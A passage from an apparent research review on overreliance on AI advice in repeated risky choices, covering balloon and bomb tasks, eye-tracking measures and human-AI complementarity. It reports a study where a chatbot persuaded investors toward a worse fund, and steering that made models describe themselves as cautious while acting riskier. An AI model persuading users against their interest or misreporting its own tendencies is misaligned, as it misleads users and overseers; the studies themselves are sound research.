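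The evidence for misplaced blame is suggestive at best. The researchers inferred blame from what players changed, but a player might delay an attack out of caution without blaming either AI. The difficulty of the games also varied in a set order, so a player who had just lost a hard game usually faced an easier one next. Players may have made some of the changes in response to the new game.

Players in the balloon task see their result within seconds, but they can still blame the wrong thing for a loss. If the advice is to aim for 64 pumps and the balloon bursts at pump 40, the player was just unlucky. But if the player raises the target to 100 and the balloon bursts at pump 80, raising the target caused the loss. Showing the recommendation next to the burst point would help players tell these cases apart.

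### Whether long experiments create overreliance

People in most of these experiments make dozens of similar choices in one sitting, and they may follow a machine because they are tired or bored. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. No money was at risk on individual answers. Each block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance through the session.

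In the trend fitted to people who did everything in one session, agreement with the wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. People also spent less time on each biography. This could mean they were paying less attention, but they might also have come to trust an AI that was usually right.

To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues had some people do the task in ten short sessions, at least an hour apart. If fatigue was the cause, these people should have relied less on wrong predictions. They did not, and in one analysis they relied on them more. But many found the repeated sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have reduced their fatigue. The researchers leave the question open. Their measure of reliance also counts people who would have made the same error without the AI.

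Voorter's thesis offers slight evidence against a general rise in reliance on AI advice over time. Participants made 16 choices with advice and then another 16, and they followed the advice about equally often in both halves. The second half added time pressure, however, which might have hidden an increase or a decrease.

The way experiments pay participants could also encourage overreliance. If careful thought earns little extra, accepting the machine's answer is a reasonable way to save effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested new payment schemes on 180 people and found that they reduced overreliance and improved the joint results of people and AI. This suggests that some overreliance depends on what experimenters reward, though it does not directly answer Zhang and colleagues. Participants in their experiment received a €10 voucher whatever they answered, and only the most accurate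 could win another €5.

The timing of the AI's suggestion appears to matter less. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared people who saw the suggestion immediately with people who had to answer first, and found no evidence that answering first reduced overreliance. Experimenters can therefore ask for a first answer to measure switching without necessarily hiding the overreliance they want to study.

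### A chatbot in the bomb task

In the master's dissertation *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, Bagnari de Seabra (2024) gave some players of the bomb task a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In this version of the task, each card turned over was worth 20 cents, but one of the 64 cards wiped out the player's winnings. A raffle decided who would be paid. Turning over 32 cards earns the most on average, €3.20. The chatbot had instructions to ask about the player's attitude to risk and then give rational advice. Everyone played two rounds, and the analysis covers 138 people.

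Players without the chatbot turned over an average of 26 cards in the first round and 23 in the second, while those with it averaged 28 in both. Players chose exactly 32 cards about 7% of the time without the chatbot and 25% with it. The groups differed mainly in how they reacted to losing. Players without the chatbot who won nothing in the first round became more cautious in the second, while chatbot users who won nothing did not.

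Becoming more cautious was a mistake for players who wanted to maximise average earnings, because they already knew the odds and the special card's position in one round revealed nothing about the next. The chatbot group's greater risk-taking therefore looks more like good use of advice than overreliance, though it added little to expected earnings. At the second-round averages, a player would expect to earn about €3.16 with the chatbot and €2.97 without it.

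The difference also depends on which players the analysis leaves out. It excludes people who turned over more than 52 cards. Judging by the printed percentages, six of them were in the control group and one was in the chatbot group. Based on the published averages, these seven turned over about 45 cards per round. If that average was the same in both groups and both rounds, including them would shrink the second-round gap from five cards to about three and a half, which would probably no longer be statistically significant.

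Bagnari de Seabra suggests that players may have felt less responsible for their choices because they shared them with the chatbot. The evidence for this is weak because it rests on a four-question scale of how much control people feel over their lives, and the answers were too inconsistent for the scale to be reliable. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot told people about the best number of cards. Players asked it for a strategy in about three-quarters of the conversations.

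### A single choice between two funds

The chatbot in the bomb task had instructions to help. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot promotes the worse option. People in their experiment chose a fund only once, so they could not learn about the adviser from earlier choices.

Participants first decided how much of 100 units of play money to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%. For a payment of x units, the final values are proportional to

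0.91(x − 2) and 0.97(x − 6).

The fund with the lower charge per payment is better up to 66 units, and the other is better from 67 upward. This holds however the index moves, so the right choice does not depend on a person's attitude to risk.

The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, tried to persuade each person to pick a randomly chosen fund. Some people were told that the chatbot belonged to a bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. Others chatted with a person who earned a commission for selling one of the funds. Three hundred investors received no advice, and 600 had each kind of adviser.

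| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Human on commission | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by nearly 24 percentage points or cut it by 29, depending on its advice. Knowing that the bank had a financial interest did not make people more resistant to the advice, but they did not know which fund would earn the bonus. The human advisers were ordinary participants. In a smaller test with professional financial advisers, the gap with the chatbot narrowed but did not close.

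These percentages allow a rough estimate of how many people the advice persuaded, assuming it only ever moved people toward the fund it promoted. The neutral chatbot persuaded about 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund to switch to the better one, and about 46% of those who would have chosen the better fund to switch to the worse one. Human advisers persuaded about 45% and 23%, respectively. People accepted more of the chatbot's good advice and more of its bad advice, much as they did with the warmer messages in Mizrak and colleagues' experiment.

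Given the odds of the index rising or falling, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested everything about six pence on average, and cost anyone at most about nine pence, so working through the fees may not have seemed worth the trouble. In a real savings plan, a similar difference in fees could cost far more.

Repeating the choice might not teach people to distrust a biased chatbot. The index rose 30% or fell 10% each period, while choosing the wrong fund cost someone who invested everything only about 2% of the final value. An investor who saw only their own result could easily attribute a good return to good advice. To discover the bias, they would have to see what the other fund would have paid.

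## Measuring attention to advice

A person who follows bad advice may have read it carefully and believed it, or may have glanced at it and gone along, and the choice alone doesn't show which. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* raises a similar problem about trust, since two people can both decide to rely on a machine when only one of them thinks it is trustworthy. Researchers therefore record where people look to learn more than their choices reveal.

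### What an eye tracker records

When people look at a screen, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, a pause known as a *fixation*, and then jump to another. An eye tracker films the pupils and estimates where each fixation falls. Before the session, the participant looks at a series of known points so that the software can match pupil positions to places on the screen. The researcher marks regions of interest, such as the recommendation, and the software assigns each fixation to a region.

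The simplest measure is the number of fixations on a region. *Dwell time* is the total time the eyes rest there. *Individual and contextual effects of attention in risky choice* (Hirmas, Engelmann and van der Weele, 2024) calls it the dominant measure of attention in its field. Researchers may also count revisits (returns to a region after looking elsewhere) and note which region a person looked at first.

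These measures show where a person looked but not why. Someone who takes longer over a decision will usually have more fixations and longer dwell times on everything. Revisits suggest that the person was comparing things, but they don't show what the person concluded. People can also stare at a number without thinking about it.

The order in which people look at information depends heavily on the layout. Hirmas and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 91 people as they accepted or rejected gambles, with the possible gain on one side of the screen and the possible loss on the other. The side explained about 27% of the variation in which amount people looked at first, while the size of the amounts explained almost none. An experimenter who always put the recommendation in the same place could easily mistake a habit of looking there for an interest in advice. Hirmas and colleagues avoided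 this problem by varying the positions.

### One balloon, three regions

Suppose a balloon task has three marked regions: the balloon, the bank and a recommendation to pump 64 times. A player's eye movements during one balloon might produce this record.

| Region | Fixations | Separate visits | Dwell time | Share of dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 40 | 5 | 12 seconds | 60% |
| Bank | 10 | 2 | 3 seconds | 15% |
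| Recommendation | 20 | 4 | 5 seconds | 25% |

The share for the recommendation is its dwell time divided by the dwell time on all three regions:

5/(12 + 3 + 5) = 0.25.

*Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making* (Cao and Huang, 2022) calculated the share in the same way, dividing the time spent on the AI's suggestion by the total time spent on the suggestion, the problem and the person's own answer.

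Marking the regions takes care. In Cavanagh and colleagues' version of the task, the balloon's current value appeared both on the balloon and in a box to its left, so a player looking at the balloon might have been judging its size or reading the money. The balloon's radius also started at 150 pixels and grew by 1.2 pixels with each pump. After 64 pumps the balloon covered about 2.3 times its original area, and stray looks are more likely to land on a larger region. One way to correct for size is to compare each region's share of looks with the share it would get if the eyes landed at random.

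The share also depends on how long the player keeps pumping. Two players might each read the recommendation for three seconds and then watch only the balloon, pumping every 0.3 seconds. One ignores the advice and stops after 30 pumps, or nine seconds, so the recommendation's share is 25%. The other follows it and pumps 64 times, which takes about 19 seconds and lowers the share to 14%. The second player then seems about half as attentive to the advice, although both read it for equally long. Measuring dwell time only before the first pump would avoid this.

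Even then, the same share can come from a player who is checking the advice or one who is obeying it. A player who doubts the advice might look back at it three times to compare it with the size of the balloon, decide that 64 is too risky and stop at 40. A player who has accepted it might look back three times to see how many pumps are left. Either could produce the record in the table. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know what each player planned before the advice and what they did after it.

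A low share is just as ambiguous. The best recommendation under the usual burst rule is always 64, so a player can memorise it on the first balloon and follow it for the rest of the session without looking again. Players can also follow spoken advice, like that of the Pepper robots, without looking. How much people look at a machine may also level off as they get used to it. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021), people met a robot in three sessions, and by the last one they looked at it about equally in the chats before and after a game, which may reflect habituation.

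The same ambiguity affects the Tsinghua finding that players looked more at the recommended value when the person led the team. Leaders may have been deciding whether to accept the value, or they may have been copying it.

### Cheaper substitutes

Webcams can track eyes outside the laboratory, but *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how data quality varies between participants. A balloon task could tolerate some tracking error if the regions of interest on the screen were large and far apart. Even with a precise laboratory tracker, Hirmas and colleagues put the gain and the loss on opposite sides of the screen to distinguish looks at one from looks at the other.

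Another method is to hide the advice until the player clicks or moves the mouse over it. The computer then records exactly when and for how long each item was open. However, a player can open the advice and look away, so these records don't show whether the player read it. Hidden advice also takes slightly more effort to consult, and advice shown only on request may affect people differently from advice they cannot avoid.

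Response time is the easiest measure to collect because the computer records it anyway. Researchers long used reaction times to infer attention in the dot-probe task, which tests whether upsetting images attract attention, but *EyeTheia* (2026) reports that these times have limited reliability and give only indirect evidence. In the balloon task, a pause before cashing out might come from reading the advice, estimating the odds or hesitating over the money. Very short times are more informative, since a player who presses a key a tenth of a second after the advice appears cannot have read it first.

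Researchers can also ask participants what the advice was. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 online participants make predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Before making a final decision, participants saw an AI's prediction and its explanation, and had to select the features that the AI had highlighted. In the balloon task, researchers could similarly ask how many pumps the machine recommended.

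A correct answer on a compulsory check shows that the person took in at least part of the advice, but not how much it influenced them. The check also makes people read more carefully than they might otherwise. Even so, participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment overrelied on panels of AI advisers that largely agreed with one another, so people can evidently read advice and still rely on it too much.

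### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

The most realistic eye-tracking evidence comes from Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, who studied intensive-care physicians in a hospital's simulation suite (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a mannequin, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart and a nurse played by an experimenter.

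After examining the patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor confirmed or changed the prescription. The researchers had invented the six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first patient's recommendation was always safe. In a trial run with other doctors, 93% of ratings agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels.

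The doctors wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes. Thirty-eight doctors took part, but the glasses could be calibrated for only 19, partly because faces vary in shape. The table combines the eye-tracking results for those 19 with the decisions of all 38.

| Result after the AI's recommendation | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
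| Average fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |
| Doctors would stop the AI from giving its doses automatically | 29% | 83% |
| Doctors wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose, ml per hour | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose, micrograms per kg per minute | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Doctors made 37% more fixations on the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, and they rejected most of that advice. They caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations if requests for a senior opinion also count as a safeguard. The nurse then tried up to three times to talk each doctor out of their decision about one unsafe recommendation. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept their decisions, but two junior doctors who had intended to stop the AI changed their minds.

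Doctors probably paid more attention to unsafe advice because they doubted it. They had just settled on a dose themselves, so an extreme recommendation conflicted with their own judgment, while a safe one usually needed little thought. Requests for another opinion fit this explanation, since they rose from 40% before the AI's advice to 57% after unsafe advice but did not rise after safe advice. Harder patients are unlikely to explain the difference, because doctors looked at the chart, monitor and mannequin about equally in safe and unsafe cases before the advice appeared.

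The extra fixations after unsafe advice did not mean that doctors investigated more thoroughly. Doctors did not look significantly more at the patient's data than after safe advice, or at the explanations, which were the same for safe and unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra fixations almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But if the averages of 75 and 94 are for each of the four explanations, the explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a moderate difference.

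The doctors made many fixations on the AI screen, but their blinking suggests they may have concentrated less on it. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's material, compared with 12 while looking at the patient, monitor or chart.

Nagendran and colleagues calculated weight of advice, a measure of how far doctors followed the AI, for each prescription. They found no strong correlation between it and doctors' fixations on the AI screen, for either drug or either kind of advice. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not correlate with how much they had looked at them.

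Doctors changed their vasopressor doses much more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were so far from what they had first prescribed. Even doctors who refused to let the AI take over may therefore have moved some way toward its dose.

In the simulations, doctors looked more at advice that was both bad and surprising. In the balloon task, good advice can be surprising too. A player who plans 30 pumps might look at a recommendation of 64 for a long time because it seems reckless, although it is the best advice available. An experimenter who took long looks as a sign of bad advice would wrongly conclude that this recommendation was bad.

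### Estimating reliance from gaze

If people's gaze reliably showed how much they relied on advice, software could detect when someone was accepting it too readily and step in before they made a mistake. Cao and Huang tested part of this idea with a spatial puzzle. Participants saw a structure of 15 coloured cubes and filled in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or, in the harder version, from below. An AI's answer appeared after they had filled in four squares. Depending on the group, the AI was right about all the squares, nearly all or about half.

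The analysis covers 35 people and 347 puzzles. The share of gaze on the AI's answer correlated at 0.19 with how closely the person's final grid matched it. It also correlated with how much people felt they had relied on the AI, at 0.37 for the harder puzzles and 0.30 for the easier ones. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for under 4% of the variation in agreement, and one of 0.37 for about 14% of the variation in felt reliance, although Cao and Huang call these relationships strong. Gaze had no detectable relationship with trust.

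Agreement was also an imperfect measure of reliance, since people filled in 99% of the squares correctly in the easier version before they had any help. Their agreement with the AI fell from 98% of squares with the perfect AI to 55% with the worst, but they looked at its answer about as much whether it was good or bad, so tracking their eyes alone would not have revealed the difference.

Of the 24 people who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 said they had solved the puzzle themselves and then compared answers. The timing of participants' gaze fits this. On easier puzzles, they directed 9% of their gaze at the AI's answer in the first half of the time after it appeared and about 17% in the second half. On harder puzzles, they directed 17% at it from the start, as one would expect if they wanted help rather than confirmation. Gaze timing may therefore distinguish checking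 from dependence better than total dwell time does.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, looked for mental states rather than reliance. They asked 54 people to judge whether 12 claims were true and showed supporting evidence on the screen with each claim. Four claims came with correct AI advice, four with incorrect advice and four with none.

| | No AI | Correct AI | Incorrect AI |
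|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

People felt more confident with advice even when it was wrong. Wrong advice did not make their decisions less accurate, perhaps because they went back to the evidence. They fixated on the evidence more often when the advice was wrong than when it was right, whereas the doctors had not gone back to the patient's data. People may have gone back here because the evidence was on the same screen and contained what they needed to decide.

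Sun and colleagues then trained several kinds of model to predict people's answers and mental states from their eye movements, testing each model on people whose data had not been used to train it. Most of the models that used data from all conditions predicted whether a decision was correct with about 79% accuracy, which is what a program would achieve by always guessing "correct", since about 79% of the decisions were correct. A better test is how often a model gives a higher score to a correct decision than to an incorrect one. These models did so between 49% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did somewhat better at separating high from low mental effort, at 51% to 69%.

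The best model also varied between conditions, which Sun and colleagues interpret as evidence that the same eye movements mean different things when advice is absent, right or wrong. That is plausible, but each condition had only about 200 decisions, so some of the variation may be noise. They propose a separate model for each condition, but to choose the right model, a system would have to detect when its advice was wrong, and it could then correct the advice instead.

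The wider literature has similar gaps. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* found that many studies report both gaze and performance without testing whether one predicts the other. Overreliance is particularly hard to infer from gaze because it also depends on how good the advice is.

### Why more looking can mean more or less trust

Studies of automation usually link more looking with less trust. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, researchers assume that people who often look at an automated process trust it less, because they are monitoring it. When people played the cooking game Overcooked with a computer partner, less looking at the partner was associated with higher trust. In Cao and Huang's puzzles, by contrast, more looking was associated with slightly more agreement.

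These findings are compatible because some of the machines acted on their own and others only gave advice. An automated system keeps working whether or not anyone watches, so people look at it mainly when they have doubts. Written advice has no effect until someone reads it, so people have to look at it before they can follow it. In a balloon task with automated pumping, frequent glances at the pump count might indicate distrust. With a recommender, a player who never looks cannot follow the advice (unless they remember it), one who looks briefly may accept it, and one who looks for a long time may doubt it. Across these three kinds of players, the correlation between looking at advice and following it could be positive, negative or close to zero.

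Differences between people can hide the pattern as well. Hirmas and colleagues deal with this by splitting attention into a person's average and the deviation from that average on each choice. For the balloon task, the second part would be

deviation = share on this balloon − the player's average share.

Suppose one player gives the recommendation 10% of their gaze on average and rarely follows it, while another gives it 30% and often follows it. Each might still follow it less on balloons where they look at it longer than usual. In the pooled data, looking longer would then be associated with following the recommendation more, even though the opposite is true for each player. Cao and Huang pooled puzzles from different people, so their correlations do not show whether the pattern came from differences between people or between puzzles solved by the same person.

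### Whether attention causes the choice

In Hirmas and colleagues' experiments, participants each decided on 160 gambles without an adviser, with equal chances of winning 20 to 38 units or losing 13 to 27. People's average attention to gains and losses was related to how strongly they disliked losses. How much their attention on each gamble differed from their own average also helped predict their choices, but only modestly.

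Looking at a loss may make it seem worse, or people who worry about losses may look at them more. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, people saw gambles with a good chance of a modest prize and gambles with a small chance of a large one. When choosing between them, people made more fixations on the safer gambles (8.7, compared with 7.6 on the long shots). When naming a price for each, they made more on the long shots (13.6, compared with 12.1 on the safer gambles). The task affected where they looked by changing what they were looking for.

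In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), people's gaze moved toward the image they would choose about a second before they responded. This timing doesn't show whether they were still forming a preference or had already made up their minds. One theory, the *gaze cascade*, is that people look longer at what they like, and looking longer in turn makes them like it more.

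To test for a causal effect, researchers have to change what people look at and see whether their choices change. Hirmas and colleagues cite several experiments that did this, for example by making an option more conspicuous or showing it for longer. Attention affected choices, though often modestly. In one experiment on moral choices, what people looked at last accounted for an estimated 11% of the variation in their decisions.

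A similar experiment with the balloon task could use players who know the burst rule and plan about 30 pumps. For each balloon, the player would state a plan, see a recommendation of either 64 or 20 pumps for either one or five seconds, and then state a final plan. The recommendation and its display time would be chosen at random for each balloon.

| Role of attention | Effect of a longer view of good advice (64) | Effect of a longer view of bad advice (20) |
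|---|---|---|
| It makes any advice more persuasive | Moves further toward it | Moves further toward it |
| It helps people judge the advice | Moves further toward it | Moves less far toward it |
| It only reflects a decision already made | No change | No change |

An eye tracker would still be necessary, because players might read the number in the first second and then look away. If showing the number for longer didn't make them look at it for longer, unchanged plans would not be evidence about attention.

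The experiment could use other balloons to test the reverse direction, whether choices influence where players look. Before the advice appeared, the computer would randomly select either the recommendation or the player's own plan and announce which one it would carry out. The player would have no decision left to make, so looking could not influence the choice. If players looked longer at advice the computer was about to carry out, then at least some of the link between gaze and following advice must come from the choice influencing gaze.

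## Human-only, AI-only and joint decisions compared

Advice from a machine can improve a person's choices without making the two together any better than the machine alone. For example, a balloon player who plans 30 pumps but moves halfway to a recommendation of 64 earns more on average than under the original plan, but less than software that always tries to pump 64 times.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards for joint decisions. *Human augmentation* means the joint result beats the person alone. *Human–AI synergy*, which other researchers call *complementarity*, means it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is enough when legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent leaving the decision to a machine. If either party could decide alone, combining them makes sense only if the joint result beats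 the better of the two.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the ordinary balloon task, a person and a well-programmed machine cannot achieve complementarity, which means doing better together than either does alone. No plan averages more than 32 points, and software that knows the burst rule already averages that. Complementarity requires each side to have something the other lacks.

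Suppose half of the balloons are large and hold up to 128 pumps, and the other half are small and hold up to 32, with every burst point in each range equally likely. The player can see which kind each balloon is, but the software cannot. The software always recommends 64 pumps, its best single number, because any number low enough for the small balloons averages at most 12.8 points across all balloons. The player is cautious and plans 30 pumps on large balloons and 10 on small ones. The table shows the average points per balloon for several ways of combining the player's plan with the software's recommendation.

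| Who decides | Large balloons | Small balloons | All balloons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 23.0 | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| Software alone | 32.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Player follows the software on large balloons only | 32.0 | 6.9 | 19.4 |
| Player follows it on every balloon | 32.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Player follows it on half of the balloons, at random | 27.5 | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| Player always goes halfway (47 or 37 pumps) | 29.7 | 0 | 14.9 |

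A player who follows the advice only on large balloons earns more than either the player or the software could alone. Overreliance removes this whole gain. If the player follows the advice on every balloon, their knowledge of the balloon's size no longer affects the decisions, and they earn exactly what the software would have earned alone.

A player with some skill at telling good advice from bad may still score lower than the software alone. People in Berger and colleagues' datasets adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. A player who followed the advice at those rates, 34% on the large balloons and 20% on the small ones, would average 15.8 points, which is better than playing alone but slightly worse than the software.

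Choosing the midpoint between the person's and the AI's number of pumps fails here, although an even split did well in Xiong and colleagues' earlier work. On the small balloons, the AI recommends so many pumps that the midpoint, 37, always bursts the balloon.

Dividing the work would be better than any of these arrangements. If the player only reported the balloon's size and the software used it to choose 64 or 16 pumps, they would average 20.0 points, the most that anyone could earn. Other systems limit which options the person may choose. In most experiments, however, the person and the software each work through the whole decision, and the person makes the final choice.

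### The same balloons and the same payoff

A fair experiment tests the person alone, the software alone and the two together on balloons with the same burst points. Over 30 balloons, the player who follows the software only on large ones finishes about 103 points ahead of it on average. If the two played different sets of balloons, the software would still finish ahead in nearly three sessions out of ten. It could never finish ahead with the same burst points, because both would earn the same on large balloons and the software would earn nothing on small ones.

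The comparison also has to use the same payoff throughout. The player alone bursts about 27% of the balloons, the successful pair about 41% and the software 75%. An experimenter who counted surviving balloons instead of points would conclude that the player does better alone.

Repeated choices make human-only and joint decisions harder to compare, because players can remember earlier advice when they later play alone. Testing them alone first avoids this, but they then start the joint round with practice, so it is safer to use a separate group for each condition.

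### What an AI does when it plays alone

The simplest AI player is a program with the best policy built in, whereas a language model has to work out a policy from a description of the game. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on a text version of the balloon task. Each model played ten balloons of each of three kinds, with a first-pump burst chance of 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128. It received the results of earlier balloons and replied with a single choice, to inflate or to stop. A program with the three burst rules built in would aim for 4, 16 and 64 pumps and average 420 points over all 30 balloons.

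The best-known models, including GPT-4, either never took a risk or risked everything every time. Two versions of Llama 2, one of them trained further for conversation, behaved in opposite ways but earned the same score. This makes sense if one never pumped and the other never stopped, because both strategies earn nothing.

The format may have contributed to these extremes. The researchers set the models to always give the same reply to the same text, and the sample question in the paper lists the finished balloons but not how many pumps the current one has had. If later questions about a balloon also omitted this, a model could only stop at once or pump until the balloon burst. Far more capable models have since replaced these, so the result is not a guide to how a current model would play.

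The same model can also play differently depending on how someone has adjusted it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four fairly small open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect and change. They told each model the reward per pump and that the balloon would burst at an unknown point, then asked it to choose a number of pumps in advance. They calculated how strongly the model leaned toward the upper half of the allowed range, rather than collecting a single answer. This measures the model's tendency to choose high numbers, not how much it would earn.

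The researchers then used *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to the numbers inside a model as it runs. In all four models, patterns derived from a model's own choices in a task shifted its choices in that task. Patterns kept only about 7% of their effect when transferred between the balloon task and the Columbia Card Task. Patterns derived from descriptions of adventurous people changed how the models described themselves in questionnaires, but did not reliably change how far they pumped the balloon.

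The researchers combined two patterns to try to make a model report more caution while making riskier choices, or the reverse. They succeeded in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Asking a model how cautious it is may therefore reveal little about how it will play.

An AI-only score therefore applies only to one system with one set of instructions and adjustments. Suppose advice leads a player to plan 34 pumps instead of 30, which raises their earnings from 23.0 to 25.0 points a balloon. If the advice came from a language model that never pumps, this would count as complementarity, because the joint result beats both the player alone and the model alone. It is still seven points below the simple program's score. An experimenter can make almost any team look good by pairing people with an AI that plays badly.

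### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 separate results. To compare tasks as different as medical diagnosis and writing, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value in the table means the joint result was better.

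| Joint result compared with | Average difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
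| The better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied widely, and almost none of the variation appears to be due to chance, so the overall average is a poor predictor for any particular task. Whether the AI showed its confidence or explained its answers made no significant difference. The estimate for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and is compatible with no gain, although it is reliably higher than the estimate for decisions.

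Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and AI accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

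Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is probably partly true, because people who accepted advice at random would end up between their own level and the AI's, and so could never beat both. But part of the pattern may arise because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. When people are stronger, they start at the level they have to beat, and any good advice they accept takes them past it, whereas when the AI is stronger, they first have to give up enough of their own answers to match it.

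Comparing teams with the better of the human-only and AI-only scores also biases the result slightly against teams. When those two scores are close and uncertain, the higher one is often higher partly by luck, so the team is compared with an inflated score. This could matter in small experiments where the human and the AI perform about equally well, but it can hardly explain a loss of half a standard deviation when the AI was better.

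Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. This is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps as much in practice as it does with the two sizes of balloon.

### How far this applies to repeated risky choices

Most people stop pumping too early, so a program given the burst rule plays better than the typical balloon player. The meta-analysis suggests that advice from such a program would help the player, but that the pair would still do worse than the program alone. Two experiments described earlier fit this pattern. In Bao and colleagues' box-opening task, the exploitative algorithm raised people's scores, but not quite to the level it reached alone in simulations. In the second round of Bagnari de Seabra's bomb task, the average choice was worth more with the chatbot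 than without it, but slightly less than always turning over the best number of cards.

Complementarity is easier when people can settle on a number between their own plan and the AI's advice, because a plan that is too low and advice that is too high can then cancel out. Balloon players can do this, but in many of the pooled decision tasks a person had to pick one answer or another.

Repetition can also change the result during a session. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people compared faces with help from an AI. After a round in which the AI was always right and people got feedback on their performance, they relied on it more and made more errors when it was wrong. Similarly, a balloon player could learn to rely on advice to pump 64 times during a run of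 large balloons, when that advice is always good, and then follow it on the small ones.

A pooled loss of 0.23 standard deviations in a test of accuracy cannot be converted into balloon points. Luck also affects a balloon player's total much more than it affects a score for correct answers.

### Recent comparisons

In one of their face-matching experiments, Kokje and colleagues asked 94 students to judge whether the two photographs in each of 192 pairs showed the same man. Each student did one block of pairs without advice and three with advice from software that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers described the software as 95% accurate in one block, 70% accurate in another and of unknown accuracy in a third, although it was the same software throughout.

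Students did better with the advice, though the gain was not quite reliable when they believed the software was only 70% accurate. They did best when they did not know its accuracy, but even then their average did not exceed the software's. When the software was wrong, they scored about 19 percentage points lower than when it was right, and lower than they had scored without advice. But it was wrong on only 14 pairs of faces, and those pairs may also have been harder for people, which could explain part of the lower score.

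Forty students beat the software when they had its advice but did not know its accuracy, and 30 beat it with no advice. These counts are weak evidence that any of the students was better than the software, because each block had only 48 pairs. A student who was right 92% of the time in the long run, slightly less often than the software, could beat it by luck in as many as a third of blocks.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used harder questions, on subjects such as science, reading comprehension and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. On 952 test questions, the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. A computer then chose between the two answers using each side's confidence, which raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini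 alone. The experiment was much too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given about 78% accuracy. The computer could not identify those questions because the AI's confidence predicted its errors poorly, and on the questions about suspicious behaviour did not predict them at all.

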